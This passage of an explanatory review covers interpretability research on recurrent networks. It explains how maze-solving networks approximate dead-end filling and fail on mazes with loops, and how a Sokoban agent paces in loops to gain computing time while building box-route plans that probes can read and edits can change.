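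The distinction matters because textbook filling, which never reopens a filled cell, can't explain one of the earlier results. Bansal's networks with recall solved a new maze when they started from the finished hidden state of another one, so they must have reopened cells they had ruled out.

A different rule would allow this. Each cell records, for each open neighbour, whether the start or the end lies beyond that neighbour, and updates these records every round. The record for neighbour u is "yes" if u is the start or the end, or if u has a "yes" for any open neighbour other than this cell. A cell is in the answer if it is the start or the end, or if it has a "yes" for at least two neighbours.

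At the tip of a side passage, the record depends only on the maze, so errors left over from an earlier problem disappear from the tips inwards. On a loop-free maze, the rule therefore reaches the right answer from any starting state. On a maze with loops, a "yes" travels all the way round the loop, and the rule keeps every cell in it. The rule always gives the same final answers as dead-end filling, so the two procedures can't be distinguished by comparing outputs, but they can be by disturbing the network during a run.

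### Mazes with loops

The usual test of extrapolation changes only the size of the maze. Both networks do well on it, although the equilibrium model loses accuracy above 59×59 cells. That model's result also depends on a limit on how much information from earlier steps its solver, Broyden's method, keeps. Knutson and colleagues found that the model failed on every 49×49 maze with a limit of 40, apparently the original setting. They raised the limit to 1,000 for their tests.

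They then varied two other properties that had been constant in all earlier work, the number of loops and the position of the start. To add loops, they generated an ordinary loop-free maze and opened each remaining wall between neighbouring junctions with probability p. Every wall opened this way creates a loop. A 9×9 maze has 16 such walls, a 19×19 maze has 81 and a 59×59 maze has 841, so the share of mazes that stay free of loops is (1 − p)¹⁶, (1 − p)⁸¹ and (1 − p)⁸⁴¹:

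| Probability p | 9×9 | 19×19 | 59×59 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 98% | 92% | 43% |
| 0.01 | 85% | 44% | 0.02% |
| 0.04 | 52% | 4% | 0% |

An early version of the paper from Knutson and colleagues reports that both networks failed on any maze with a loop, because they always left loops in their answers. The accuracy of such a network can be no higher than the shares in the table. Both networks' accuracy fell steeply as p rose from 0 to 0.04.

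On mazes with loops, running the networks for more than 30 iterations changed nothing, as expected if they fill dead ends. By then the procedure has no dead ends left to fill. More iterations help only when a maze is so large that the procedure is still working when it stops.

### Starts with several open neighbours

In the original data, the start always has exactly one open neighbour. When Knutson and colleagues allowed the start to be anywhere, accuracy on 9×9 mazes fell from 1.00 to 0.72 for Bansal's network and from 1.00 to 0.94 for the equilibrium model. Some of the new mazes still had a start with one open neighbour, so the drop was larger on the others. Accuracy fell steadily as the number of open neighbours rose from one to four.

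Dead-end filling solves such mazes. Moving the start of the small loop-free maze two cells to the right, to the first junction, turns the two cells it leaves into another side passage, which the procedure fills in two rounds. So dead-end filling itself can't cause this failure.

The share of failures stayed roughly the same as the mazes grew. A procedure that ran out of time or lost information over long distances would fail more often on larger mazes, so the fault is probably near the start. Many of the mistakes were in the start cell or right next to it, but in other cases large parts of the route were missing.

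The training data may explain some of this. If the start always has only one open neighbour in the training mazes, that neighbour is always on the route. A network could then learn to mark every open cell next to the start as part of the route, and training would never correct it. This is consistent with the plots of the 33×33 maze, in which marks spread outwards from the start. It would explain extra cells beside the start, but not missing stretches of the route.

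### Training on mazes with loops

The networks had never seen a loop, so an obvious remedy is to include some in training. Knutson and colleagues trained new networks on 100,000 mazes of 9×9 cells, with p set to 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.1, 0.5 or 0.99. They used three designs: Bansal's network, a simpler equilibrium model that they built because they couldn't adapt the original's training code, and a feed-forward network with 30 layers. They tested each network on 1,000 mazes for every combination of size and p.

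Overall accuracy jumped when p in training rose from 0 to 0.01, especially for Bansal's design. At p = 0.01, about 15% of the training mazes contain a loop. Some improvement was inevitable because most of the test mazes had loops and the training data now resembled them more, but it is surprising that so few training mazes with loops were enough.

However, as p in training increased, the networks became worse at extrapolating to larger mazes. Knutson and colleagues found no clear pattern in the sizes and values of p that a network could handle, except that accuracy fell as the test mazes became less like the training mazes. The answers also no longer matched any procedure they could identify. They suggest that the loops may have led Bansal's network to a different class of algorithm, which it carries out only approximately.

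The new task is harder in ways that could account for this. A maze with loops can have several shortest paths, but its label shows only one, so the network also has to learn how the labels break ties. A 9×9 maze with every wall open has 70 shortest paths between opposite corners. *Classical Energies Learn to Reason 1,000x Faster than Looped Models* uses looped mazes for development that each have at least 512 shortest paths, and the tie-break decides most of the labels.

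Storing distances may also cause trouble, because distances grow with the maze, whereas marking a cell as filled takes the same yes-or-no value at any maze size. A network that learned to store distances on 9×9 mazes was not trained on the larger values it needs at 29×29.

### A misgeneralized goal, or a rule outside its range?

Knutson and colleagues suggest that the failures on looped mazes may be caused by goal misgeneralization, in which a system stays competent in new situations but pursues something other than what its training was meant to teach. They also ask whether these networks learn the simplest algorithm that fits the training data.

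The network's behaviour on looped mazes supports the first reading. It reliably outputs the cells that survive dead-end filling, although its designers wanted the shortest route. The two are identical on the training mazes, so nothing in the data indicated which one to compute.

Dead-end filling doesn't need to represent a goal. The rule looks at a cell and its neighbours, and it never compares routes or measures their length. On a looped maze, it leaves a complete ring in the output, so the output isn't a route at all. A sorting program that works on whole numbers but garbles fractions fails in the same way, and nobody would say it had the wrong goal. The comparison with goal misgeneralization is useful in one way, because here too perfect accuracy, both in training and on mazes 100 times larger in area, did not reveal what the network had learned.

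Simplicity fits the evidence somewhat better. Dead-end filling needs only one yes-or-no value per cell, while handling loops needs a stored distance, which doesn't help on loop-free training mazes. But training on loop-free mazes doesn't force every network to learn dead-end filling. The simpler equilibrium model, also trained without loops, solved looped mazes better than the other two designs. In one example, it found a shortest route of length 9 that differed from the label. In another, it found a valid route of length 11, though the shortest had length 8. The learned procedure therefore depends on the network and its training method as well as the data.

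### What counts as learning an algorithm

Knutson and colleagues say a network has learned an algorithm if the algorithm is "correct and interpretable" and "scales to harder problems". They conclude that the networks meet this standard only partially.

Whether dead-end filling counts as correct depends on which mazes the tester includes, because it works on loop-free mazes but not on others. Judging networks by correctness also ranks those trained on mazes with loops above the original, since they solved more of the test mazes, even though a known procedure predicts only the original network's output. An algorithm that is wrong for some inputs is still an algorithm, so it is better to ask separately which procedure a network follows and on which problems that procedure works.

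A stricter way to identify the learned procedure is to propose one and check whether it predicts the network's answers, including its mistakes, on kinds of problems that weren't used to come up with it. Larger mazes are a weak test because every correct method solves them. Mazes with loops are a much stronger test, and dead-end filling correctly predicts the answers of Bansal's network on them. But the network fails on mazes with open starts, which dead-end filling would solve. The best description for now is that the network follows something close to dead-end filling as long as the start is a dead end, and that its treatment of the start is still unexplained.

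Matching outputs should not be enough, as the rule with stored records shows. The intermediate steps and the response to interference should match too. Suppose that, during a run, an experimenter opens a wall between the route and the tip of a filled side passage. Textbook filling would leave the passage filled, because it never reopens a cell. The rule with stored records would reopen the passage one cell per round, starting at the tip. Bansal's team has already moved the end point of a maze during a run, and changing a wall in the same way could test which of the two procedures a maze network follows.

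## Why does a Sokoban agent walk in circles before it pushes a box?

Most of the circles seem to give the agent's network more computing time before the agent makes a move it can't undo. In the experiments with strings and mazes, the experimenter chose the number of iterations. An agent that plays a game usually runs a fixed number of iterations per move, but it can get more by making more moves. A recurrent agent for the puzzle game Sokoban learned to do this, although its training penalized every step and never rewarded computing time. There is good evidence for this explanation of most of its circles, but some probably have other causes.

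### One push can lose a level

Hiroyuki Imabayashi created Sokoban, whose name means "warehouse keeper", in 1981. The player walks around a walled grid and has to get every box onto a target square. Walking into a box pushes it one square ahead, if that square is free. The player can't pull boxes, so many moves are irreversible and a mistake can make a level unsolvable (Weber, Racanière and colleagues, 2017, *Imagination-Augmented Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning*).

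In this small level, # is a wall, @ the player, $ a box and the dot a target:

```
#######
#     #
# $@  #
#   . #
#######
```

One step to the left makes the puzzle unsolvable, because it pushes the box against the left wall, and the player would have to stand inside that wall to push it back out. The box can then only slide up and down the first column, while the target is in the fourth. The shortest solution takes seven moves: the player walks round to the top of the box, pushes it down, walks round to its left side and pushes it right twice.

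A maze network can correct a wrong pixel in a later iteration, before the experimenter reads its answer, but a Sokoban agent has to act while it is still computing. Sokoban also has no known shortcut like dead-end filling. Bush, Chung and colleagues note in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that the game is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory.

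### The DRC network

Earlier planning agents had special parts for looking ahead. The one Weber's team built has a network that predicts the next picture of the board, and it imagines several moves ahead for each possible action. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) asked whether a general-purpose network, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), could learn to plan without such parts.

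An LSTM is a recurrent network with learned gates that control what it stores, erases and passes on. A ConvLSTM arranges its hidden state as a grid that matches the board and updates it with convolutional filters. DRC(3,3) has three such layers and runs them three times per move:

s_t = f(f(f(s_{t−1}, i_t), i_t), i_t)

Here i_t is the encoded picture of the board at step t, s_t is the hidden state after that step, and f is one iteration, meaning one pass through the three layers. The network has weight tying and recall. After the third iteration, a small feed-forward network turns the state into a probability for each move and an estimate of future reward.

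Unlike the maze networks, the DRC starts each move with the hidden state from the end of the previous move, so it can continue an unfinished computation. Each iteration also receives a summary of the whole board from the previous iteration, so information doesn't have to travel square by square.

Repeating the layers within a move was not essential. Guez and colleagues compared DRC(3,3) with DRC(9,1), which runs nine different layers once per move and still carries its state from move to move. DRC(9,1) learned more slowly, but after a billion training steps on harder levels it solved 94% of them, compared with 91.5% for DRC(3,3). A single layer run nine times per move did worse than DRC(3,3).

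### Training with rewards alone

Guez's team trained the network by reinforcement learning, which gives no examples of good moves. The network plays, receives rewards, and adjusts its parameters to get more of them. The usual rewards for Sokoban come from Weber's team:

| Event | Reward | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Each step | −0.1 | Encourages fast solutions |
| Box placed on a target | +1 | Encourages progress |
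| Box pushed off a target | −1 | Prevents the agent from collecting the same reward repeatedly |
| Level finished | +10 | Makes solving the level worth most |

An agent that places four boxes in 30 steps earns 4 + 10 − 3 = 11 points. Guez and colleagues list the step penalty as −0.01, although they say they follow the earlier scheme. Training also discounts later rewards by 3% per step, so a reward 30 steps away counts for 40% of its value.

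After each move, training changes the parameters in the direction

(g_t − v_t) · ∇ log π(a_t)

where π(a_t) is the probability that the network gave to the move it made, g_t is the reward that followed and v_t is the reward it had predicted. If a move turns out better than predicted, it becomes more likely, and if worse, less likely. This method is called model-free because the agent has no built-in simulator of the game and nothing trains it to predict the next board. Any looking ahead has to develop inside the general-purpose layers.

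Guez and colleagues trained their agents on 900,000 computer-generated levels with four boxes on a 10×10 board. After a billion steps, DRC(3,3) solved 99% of new levels of the same kind. A large feed-forward residual network solved 96%, and the imagining agent, which they retrained under the same conditions, solved 84%. The DRC's success rate fell by only 3.5 percentage points on levels with seven boxes.

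Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues repeated the training for two billion steps and released the resulting network, which has 1.29 million parameters (*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, 2024). It solved 99.3% of ordinary levels and 76.6% of a "medium" set containing only levels that a weaker network had failed in ten attempts. A residual network with more than twice as many parameters solved 59.4% of the medium set.

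### Forced thinking steps

Guez and colleagues tested whether the DRC could use more computing time by replacing its first moves in each level with an action that does nothing. In each of these thinking steps, the network sees the same board again and runs three more iterations. Up to ten thinking steps raised the solve rate on medium levels by about 5%. A recurrent network with an ordinary LSTM, which has no grid, did not improve.

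Taufeeque and colleagues got a similar result with their own network. Six thinking steps, or 18 extra iterations, let it solve 4.7% more levels. The gain shrank slightly as they raised the number to 16. It is the difference between a larger group of levels that the network gained and a smaller group that it lost:

| | Solved with six thinking steps | Not solved with six |
|---|---|---|
| Solved with none | 74.4% | 2.2% |
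| Not solved with none | 6.9% | 16.5% |

The 2.2% are a mild form of overthinking, although some of these levels may simply be ones where a different opening happened to fail.

Thinking steps helped most on levels whose shortest solutions were long. On levels the agent solved only with thinking steps, it typically collected rewards too early without them. It placed its first box on a target about four steps earlier than in the successful run, and the second and third boxes also arrived too early. *Pacing Outside the Box* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024), a shorter account of the project, adds that the fourth box reached its target sooner when the agent had thinking steps. In one of these levels, the agent without thinking steps pushed one box a square to the right, then blocked a second box's path while moving a third. With six thinking steps, it moved the third box first and solved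 the level.

Forced waiting might help just by preventing a fatal push during the first six steps, and Taufeeque and colleagues accept that this accounts for some of the gain. But the board is the same when the waiting ends, so an agent with an unchanged hidden state would then make the same fatal push. If the agent makes a better push instead, the extra iterations must have changed its hidden state in a useful way.

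The DRC's last few layers accept only 10×10 boards. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced them with a simple rule that combines the readings from all squares, so that the network could play on boards of any size. On most collections of hand-made levels, two to four thinking steps helped somewhat, and more gave no further benefit. The network needed 128 thinking steps (384 iterations) to solve one large level. It solved another with up to 16 thinking steps but failed with 32 or more.

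### Loops that leave every box alone

Without forced thinking steps, the DRC sometimes walks in a loop and returns to where it started without touching a box. Taufeeque and colleagues call this pacing. A four-step loop loses 0.4 points and leaves the board as it was, but it also gives the network 12 more iterations, during which only the player's position changes.

Taufeeque and colleagues recorded every loop the agent made on the medium levels and merged overlapping ones, leaving 13,702. If the run covered all 50,000 levels, this is roughly one loop for every four levels. Most loops began within the first five steps, when all four boxes still need a route and a bad push can do the most damage.

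Taufeeque's team also checked whether loops occur when the agent's plan is poor. They read the plan with a probe, a simple model trained to predict from the hidden state the direction in which a box will next leave each square. Bush's team had developed probes of this kind and found such directions in a DRC agent that they trained separately. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes how the network from Taufeeque's team builds its plans.

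The F1 score measures how well these predictions match the boxes' later movements. It combines the share of predictions that are right with the share of actual movements that the probe finds, and a perfect score is 100%. The average F1 was 51% where loops began and 68% where the agent did not loop. The agent therefore tends to loop when its plan still predicts its later actions poorly.

The plan also improved faster during loops, by 0.96 points per step compared with 0.60 outside them. A figure in the appendix gives 1.40 and 0.84, nearly the same ratio. The steps outside loops came from similar moments in other levels, so the difference isn't just due to plans improving quickly at the start of a level.

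But this faster improvement adds little to the first result, since a worse plan has more room to improve. A plan at 51% is 49 points short of perfect, and a gain of 0.96 points closes 2.0% of that gap. A plan at 68% is 32 points short, and a gain of 0.60 points closes 1.9%. Relative to the remaining gap, a step in a loop seems to improve the plan about as much as any other step. The advantage of a loop is that the agent can improve its plan without pushing a box.

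### Replacing loops with thinking steps

If the agent loops because its network needs more iterations, it should not need to loop when it gets those iterations another way. When Taufeeque and colleagues forced six thinking steps at the start of each level, about 75% of the loops in the first five steps disappeared. DRC(1,1), a smaller network with one layer that runs once per move, lost about 60% of its early loops.

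In a second experiment, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced loops one at a time, giving the agent N thinking steps just before it would have begun a loop of N steps. They then compared its later moves with those it had made after the real loop. In at least 60% of levels, the next 30 moves were identical. The median solution in the training set is also 30 moves long, so in many of these levels the agent probably played the same way to the end.

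This is strong evidence that the route of the loop usually doesn't matter, since standing still has the same effect. It is weaker evidence that the extra iterations matter, because an agent that strayed by accident and came back might also make the same moves after standing still. A stricter control would remove both the loop and the thinking steps and check whether the agent then plays worse.

### Giving the agent a cheaper way to wait

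The original agent has no action for standing still, so it can delay a push only by walking. Taufeeque and colleagues retrained it with a NOOP, a "do nothing" action that carries a smaller penalty than an ordinary step. The retrained agent used NOOPs in place of loops, and the total delay from NOOPs and loops stayed roughly constant.

If the loops were just clumsy navigation, they would probably have continued after the agent gained a new action, and they would not have shrunk by about as much as the waiting grew. The total delay hardly changed, although a lower penalty might have led the agent to wait much longer. This suggests that the delay depends more on how much computing time is useful than on the exact penalty for taking it.

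The solve rate, however, fell from 70% to 60%, which the paper calls similar performance. This ten-point drop is more than twice the gain from six thinking steps. Part of it may be chance, because Taufeeque and colleagues report that their training runs were unstable and varied widely. Even so, the two agents differ in skill, and the weaker one may need more time to reach an equally good plan. The switch from loops to NOOPs is therefore more convincing than the exact match in total delay.

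### Loops with other causes

Some loops are probably accidents. Taufeeque and colleagues argue against this because the residual network almost never loops, which they take as evidence that training is long enough to remove harmful loops. But that network has no memory between moves. If it returns to the same board, it gives every move the same probability as before and may repeat the loop many times. Loops do far less harm to the DRC, because its hidden state has changed by the time it gets back. Training could easily remove the harmful loops from the residual network and still leave less harmful, accidental ones in the DRC.

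Other loops come from a tie between two equally good paths. Taufeeque and colleagues built a level with one box next to its target and two such paths for the agent. The agent took three steps to the right, went back to its starting point and then went left. When they altered the hidden state at the first step to favour one path, the agent followed that path without turning back. These loops also come from an unfinished computation, but the agent already has a good plan and only needs to choose between equal routes. Thinking steps might remove them too, so the replacement experiments can't distinguish them from loops that give the network time to improve a bad plan.

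The F1 scores at the start of loops overlap with those at other times, so some loops begin with a plan that is as good as usual. With more than 13,000 loops, a difference in average F1 can be very reliable and still explain little about why any particular loop occurred.

The replacement experiments give a rough idea of how many loops have another cause:

- **Early loops that remain.** About 25% of early loops survived six thinking steps. Some of these may have needed more than six.
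- **New loops after a replacement.** In 17.6% of cases, the agent began another loop within N steps of receiving its N thinking steps. After a real loop, this happened in only 1.2% of cases.
- **Different later moves.** In up to 40% of levels, the agent's moves differed at some point in the next 30 steps. This probably overstates the problem, because choosing a different but equally good route counts as a difference.

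Thinking steps thus fail to replace roughly a sixth to a quarter of the loops, and at most two fifths. All of these could be accidental. Some of the loops that thinking steps did replace could be accidental too, but the NOOP result makes it unlikely that most loops are.

The network also doesn't seem to keep a record of whether it is pacing. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a linear probe to detect loops from the hidden state, and its F1 was only 31%, compared with 12.8% for a probe that always answers yes. The 12.8% baseline implies that the agent spent about 7% of the steps in the test data in loops. A linear probe can miss information stored in a more complicated form. But the low score fits a simple explanation of pacing, in which the network has no separate rule for gaining time to compute. As long as its plan doesn't yet favour a particular push, harmless steps may simply be the most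 probable moves, and each one runs the network for three more iterations.

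## What does the Sokoban agent compute during the extra steps?

During the extra steps, the network builds and corrects a plan of where to push each box. It stores the plan in its hidden state, one square at a time, and simple probes can read it long before the agent acts on it. With each iteration, the filters lengthen the planned routes from both ends, erase stretches that run into walls and resolve conflicts between routes. Editing the plan changes the agent's moves. But the stored routes weaken with distance, so more steps don't help beyond a certain board size.

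### Reading the plan with probes

The DRC's hidden state has 32 numbers per board square in each layer. Bush and colleagues tested whether these numbers represent two facts about each square: the direction in which a box will next leave it, and the direction from which the player will next step onto it. The possible values for each are up, down, left, right and never. The correct value depends on how the agent goes on to play, so the researchers had to run each level to its end before labeling any square.

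In the small level from the previous section, the shortest solution pushes the box down once and then right twice. At the start, the box labels are D (down) and R (right) on three squares and "never" everywhere else:

```
#######
#     #
# D   #
# RR. #
#######
```

The probe gives each of the five values a score,

s_k = w_k · g

where g is the list of 32 numbers at one square and w_k is a list of 32 weights for value k. The value with the highest score is the prediction. The whole probe has 160 parameters, which is far too few to solve Sokoban. As a check, Bush's team trained the same kind of probe on the picture of the board, and it did much worse. The network must therefore have computed most of what the probe reads. Giving the probe the eight surrounding squares as well barely helped, so the information about a square is stored at that square.

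Taufeeque and colleagues trained similar probes on all three layers of their own agent at once. Their box probe predicted over 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead, which is longer than most solutions. This figure excludes the first five steps of each game, when the plan is still forming.

A network can have such a plan without extra iterations. The residual network that Taufeeque and colleagues trained for comparison has no memory between moves, yet a box probe on its layers reached an F1 score of 84.5%. The network recomputes the whole plan at every move, and the plan doesn't improve as the game goes on.

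### How the plan changes

The DRC's plan improves with time. Bush and colleagues gave their agent five thinking steps at the start of 1,000 games and read the plan after each of the 15 iterations. The plan's accuracy rose steadily in all three layers. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the planned routes also grew longer.

Drawing the plan on the board after each iteration shows how it develops. Routes grow forward from boxes and backward from targets until they meet, and several can grow in the same iteration. The network also revises them. In one level, the plan first pushed a box down a corridor, which would have locked the player out of another part of the board. Within a few iterations, the plan switched the box to a longer route. In another level, the plan first sent two boxes to the same target, then sent one of them elsewhere a few iterations later.

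Bush's team also tried boards unlike any in training. The network still planned routes from boxes to targets when the board had no player, although in some of these levels the plan later vanished. When the team added a wall across a planned route during a game, the network planned a way around it. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the network used the shortcut in some levels and ignored it in others. The researchers suspect that the network treats some routes as finished. These levels were hand-made and picked as illustrations, so they show what the network can do but not how often it does so.

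A more systematic test used 80 levels for each of four corridor lengths. The player starts next to a box, which is next to a target in the entrance to a corridor. Pushing the box onto that target earns a reward at once but blocks the corridor, and another box and target are at the far end. To solve at least half of the levels, the agent needed no thinking steps for corridors of 2 squares, two for corridors of 10 and three for corridors of 14. We would expect this if a route grows backward from the far end at a limited speed and the harmful push looks good until the route reaches the entrance. Plots of the plan in the longest corridors show this happening.

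The agent's plans and its benefit from extra thinking steps also emerged together during training. Bush's team saved a copy of the network every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. The better a plan could be decoded from a copy with the probes, the more additional levels that copy solved when given five thinking steps.

### Editing the plan

A probe can find information that the network never uses, so both teams changed the hidden state and watched what the agent did. To make the network represent value k at a square, Bush and colleagues added w_k, the probe's weight vector for k, to the 32 numbers at that square.

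They built 200 levels in which the player can walk to the boxes by a short or a long path, and 200 in which one box can reach its target by a short or a long route. The agent normally takes the short one. The researchers added "never" to the squares of the short route and the right direction to the first square of the long one. An edit succeeded if the agent then solved the level the long way. As a control, they added random weights of similar size:

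| Layer edited | Player's path | Random control | Box's route | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The edits worked far more often than the random controls. But most of the controls still succeeded in roughly 30% of levels, so merely disturbing the short route is sometimes enough to send the agent the other way.

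Bush's team also tested the agent on 200 levels with the blocked-corridor trap, all of which it failed without thinking steps. They edited the agent's representation of the corridor entrance to encode that the player would step there, or of the box to encode that it would move aside. With a suitable layer and strength, these edits supplied the part of the plan that the extra steps would have computed, and the agent solved levels that it otherwise solved only after thinking steps.

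Taufeeque and colleagues set a harder test. They edited the agent's hidden state at any point in ordinary difficult levels, and a box then moved in the direction they had chosen 49.3% of the time on average. Many of the chosen moves would have ruined the level, for example by pushing a box against a wall it could never leave, and the agent tended not to make them. The researchers therefore also reported a best case, in which at least one of the three alternative directions worked without such a mistake, and this rate was 82.5%. They suggest that the edits sometimes failed because they changed only one square, while the rest of the hidden state still encoded the old route.

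The probe for the player's direction shows why such tests are necessary. It predicted the player's path fairly well (F1 score of 72.3%), but editing with it changed the agent's moves as intended only 7.1% of the time on average and 20.7% at best. The agent's walking seems to follow from the box plan, so the player's path is easy to predict but hard to change separately. The agent can also correct its box plan after an edit. In a nearly empty level, it followed an imposed detour for four steps, then computed and took a shorter route once the editing stopped.

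*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) tested whether AI research agents could rediscover these results. A group of agents received the trained Sokoban network and were asked whether it plans, without access to the web or the 2025 findings. On average, they recovered 75.8% of the findings. They did well on probing and less well on edits, and they missed that routes grow from both ends. This only partly confirms the findings, because Chung also worked on the 2025 paper and the underlying language models may have seen it in training.

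### Channels that stand for a push

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* shows that probes are not needed to read the plan. It examines the network that Taufeeque's team released, which has 32 channels in each of its three layers. A channel is one number per square, so it can be drawn as a map of the board. The researchers looked at all 96 maps and sorted them by what a strong value at a square means:

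| Group | Channels | Meaning of a strong value at a square |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | A box on this square will move in the channel's direction |
| Player movement | 10 | The player will leave this square in the channel's direction |
| Combined | 29 | Two or more of these directions |
| Next action | 8 | The player's next move |
| Objects | 8 | Mostly targets, sometimes a box or the player |
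| No label | 21 | Unclear |

The first three groups make up the 59 path channels. In the small level above, a "box down" channel would be strongly active on the box's square, and a "box right" channel would be strongly active on the two squares to the left of the target.

Some movement channels cover roughly the next 10 steps, and others cover 10 to 50 steps ahead. The network needs both because two boxes may cross the same square in different directions. Suppose one box is about to be pushed right from a square and another will be pushed down from it later. The short-term "right" channel is active at that square and suppresses the short-term "down" channel. A long-term "down" channel holds the later push. After the first push, the suppression ends and the value moves into the short-term "down" channel.

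To test whether the path channels hold the plan, the researchers erased what a channel had stored from the previous step and let the network recompute it from the current picture and the other channels. Erasing the 59 path channels this way cut the solve rate on medium levels by 57.6%, and erasing the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. Because the first group is larger, they also erased a random 37 of the path channels, which cut the solve rate by 41.3%. The plan therefore sits mostly in the path channels, though the others store something useful too, since erasing them also lowered the solve rate.

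Directly editing the box-movement channels made the agent take the intended alternative move 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% for the earlier box probe. The margins of error overlap, so the channels' main advantage is simplicity. Edits to the next-action channels succeeded about 99% of the time, but this is weak evidence about planning because those channels only pass the chosen move to the output.

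### How a route forms

Once we know what each channel means, we can read the filters between channels as rules. A filter in the DRC is three squares wide, so it can pass a value to a neighbouring square.

Filters that act on the picture start a route by placing values next to boxes, targets and the player. Forward and backward filters then extend it. In a "box right" channel, the forward filter strengthens the square to the right of an active one, because a box pushed right will be there next. The backward filter strengthens the square to the left, because the box must have come from there. Other filters pass values between channels of different directions, which lets a route turn a corner. These are weaker than the forward and backward ones, so routes tend to run straight until something blocks them.

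The input image and the channels that mark objects add negative values at walls and at squares beyond a route's target, which stops the route from extending into them.

The paper follows these rules through a level with one box and two equally good routes, down then right or right then down. In the small level above, the second route would put R, R and D in the middle row, so the two routes disagree about the box's own square. The paper's level develops like this:

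1. By the second iteration, the beginnings and ends of both routes are visible, and "down" and "right" are about equally strong on the box's square.
2. The filters extend both routes straight ahead and around corners, from the box and from the target at the same time.
3. At each square, every short-term direction channel strengthens itself and weakens the others. A slight lead therefore grows, and the paper calls this a winner-takes-all mechanism. The "down" channel strengthens itself slightly more than "right" does, which breaks the tie.
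4. By the sixth iteration, "down" has won on the box's square, and over the next few iterations the rest of the plan falls into line.

The network runs three iterations per move, so it makes its first move before it has settled the tie. If the agent waits for one step, the network settles the tie before the agent moves.

When the researchers set the filters connecting the "down" and "right" channels to zero, both routes stayed active indefinitely. Competition between the channels therefore makes the network settle on one route.

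### Taking back a bad route

Negative values stop a route at a wall. The filters that spread positive values along a route spread negative ones in the same way, so a route that ends at an obstacle fades from the obstacle back towards its start.

The paper shows this on a 20×20 level. A route growing backward from the target reaches a junction where it can continue straight up or turn. The filters for going straight are stronger, so the route goes up, turns at a wall and runs into a second wall. A negative value appears there and spreads back along the route to the junction. This weakens the straight option, so the route turns at the junction instead and joins the one coming from the box.

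To confirm the cause, the researchers changed the negative value at the second wall to positive. The network then kept the bad route and planned to push the box through the wall. They repeated the test in 512 levels, at points where a planned square next to a negative value had lost more than half its strength in one step. Making the neighbouring value positive preserved the square in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term ones. A lower figure is expected for short-term channels, since they also lose strength when a competing direction wins.

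The network doesn't appear to count the length of a route. It usually picks the shorter route because its filters extend all routes at about the same speed, so the shorter one connects first. The researchers started the network from a hidden state with two half-built routes, one 13 squares long and the other 7. When each needed two more squares, the network chose the 13-square route, which arrived with a stronger value. When the long route needed three more squares and the short one needed two, it chose the short one. The network therefore seems to favor the route completed first over the one that takes the fewest steps, which bears on whether the process counts as search.

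### From the plan to a move

The network turns the box plan into a plan for the player by shifting it one square. To push a box down, the player has to stand above it, so a "player down" channel copies the "box down" channel one square higher up. The player-movement channels then extend routes from the player to the boxes. The next-action channels pick out the direction at the player's current square, and a pooling step spreads it across the board for the output layers to use.

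After each move, the picture shows the player and perhaps a box in a new place. The filters that detect the player and boxes add values of the opposite sign at the new positions, which removes the step just taken from the plan. The rest of the plan stays in the hidden state for the next move.

Four more networks trained with different random seeds all developed path channels and extension filters, and most also developed the competition between directions. In the main network, this competition emerged within about 19 million training steps, less than 1% of the total.

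Parts of the computation remain unexplained. The agent sometimes pushes one box a few squares, then another, then returns to the first to save walking, and this account doesn't explain how it decides to switch. Moving an obstacle or the player by one square can also change which plan the agent chooses, for no apparent reason. In one level built by Taufeeque and colleagues, the agent tries indefinitely to put two boxes on the same target, so the correction that Bush's team saw in their agent isn't reliable in every network.

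### Larger boards

Taufeeque and colleagues could also use the replacement output rule from the thinking-step experiments to test how well the network plans on larger boards. The rule agreed with the original output on 77.9% of moves in medium levels, so the rule itself is a handicap.

On collections of levels made for human players, the network gave these results:

| Size of level | Levels | Solved |
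|---|---|---|
| Within 10×10 | 486 | 221 (45%) |
| One side longer than 10 | 203 | 38 (19%) |
| Both sides longer than 10 | 484 | 64 (13%) |

The largest levels it solved had three to four times the area of the training boards. But size accounts for only part of the drop, because the collections differ widely in difficulty. The network solved 14 of the 19 larger levels in one easy collection, and none of the 40 levels in a hard collection where no level has both sides longer than 10.

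Taufeeque's team therefore built levels that are long but simple. The player has to push boxes from the left side to targets on the right along a corridor folded into vertical lanes. The network solved every such level up to 15×15 and failed from 16×16 upwards, however many thinking steps it had. On the larger levels, it pushed the boxes through some of the lanes but never found the rest of the way. Bansal's maze networks, by contrast, could keep solving larger mazes if they ran for longer.

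*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* attributes the failure to values shrinking slightly each time a filter passes them to the next square. On a 40×40 board, the plan died out after 10 to 15 squares. If the filters passed on 80% of a value per square, for example, only 3.5% would be left after 15 squares, and further iterations would deliver the same 3.5% again. Training on 10×10 boards did not require stronger filters, because boxes and targets were never very far apart.

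The researchers then multiplied the filters that update and maintain the hidden state by 1.2, without retraining. After this change, the network solved zig-zag levels up to 25×25. It also solved a 40×40 version of the junction level, having previously solved the 20×20 version but not the 30×30 one. The output rule had not changed, so the earlier failures must have come from the plan. In the 80% example, multiplying by 1.2 raises the share of the value passed on at each square to 96%, so 54% survives 15 squares.

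Stronger filters soon cause a different failure. The paper's main text says the network solved a 40×40 level with a factor of 1.4, but its appendix gives the factor for that success as 1.2 and shows the network failing at 1.4 on the 40×40 junction level. In that failure, the plan got stuck in a loop, and values elsewhere on the board changed chaotically from step to step. In the example, a factor of 1.4 would raise the share to 112%, so values would grow as they spread, including those on wrong routes that the network needs to erase. These percentages are only an illustration, because the real network limits how large its values can get. Even at 1.2, routes on much larger boards faded before they were complete.

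## Do transformers that repeat their layers behave the same way?

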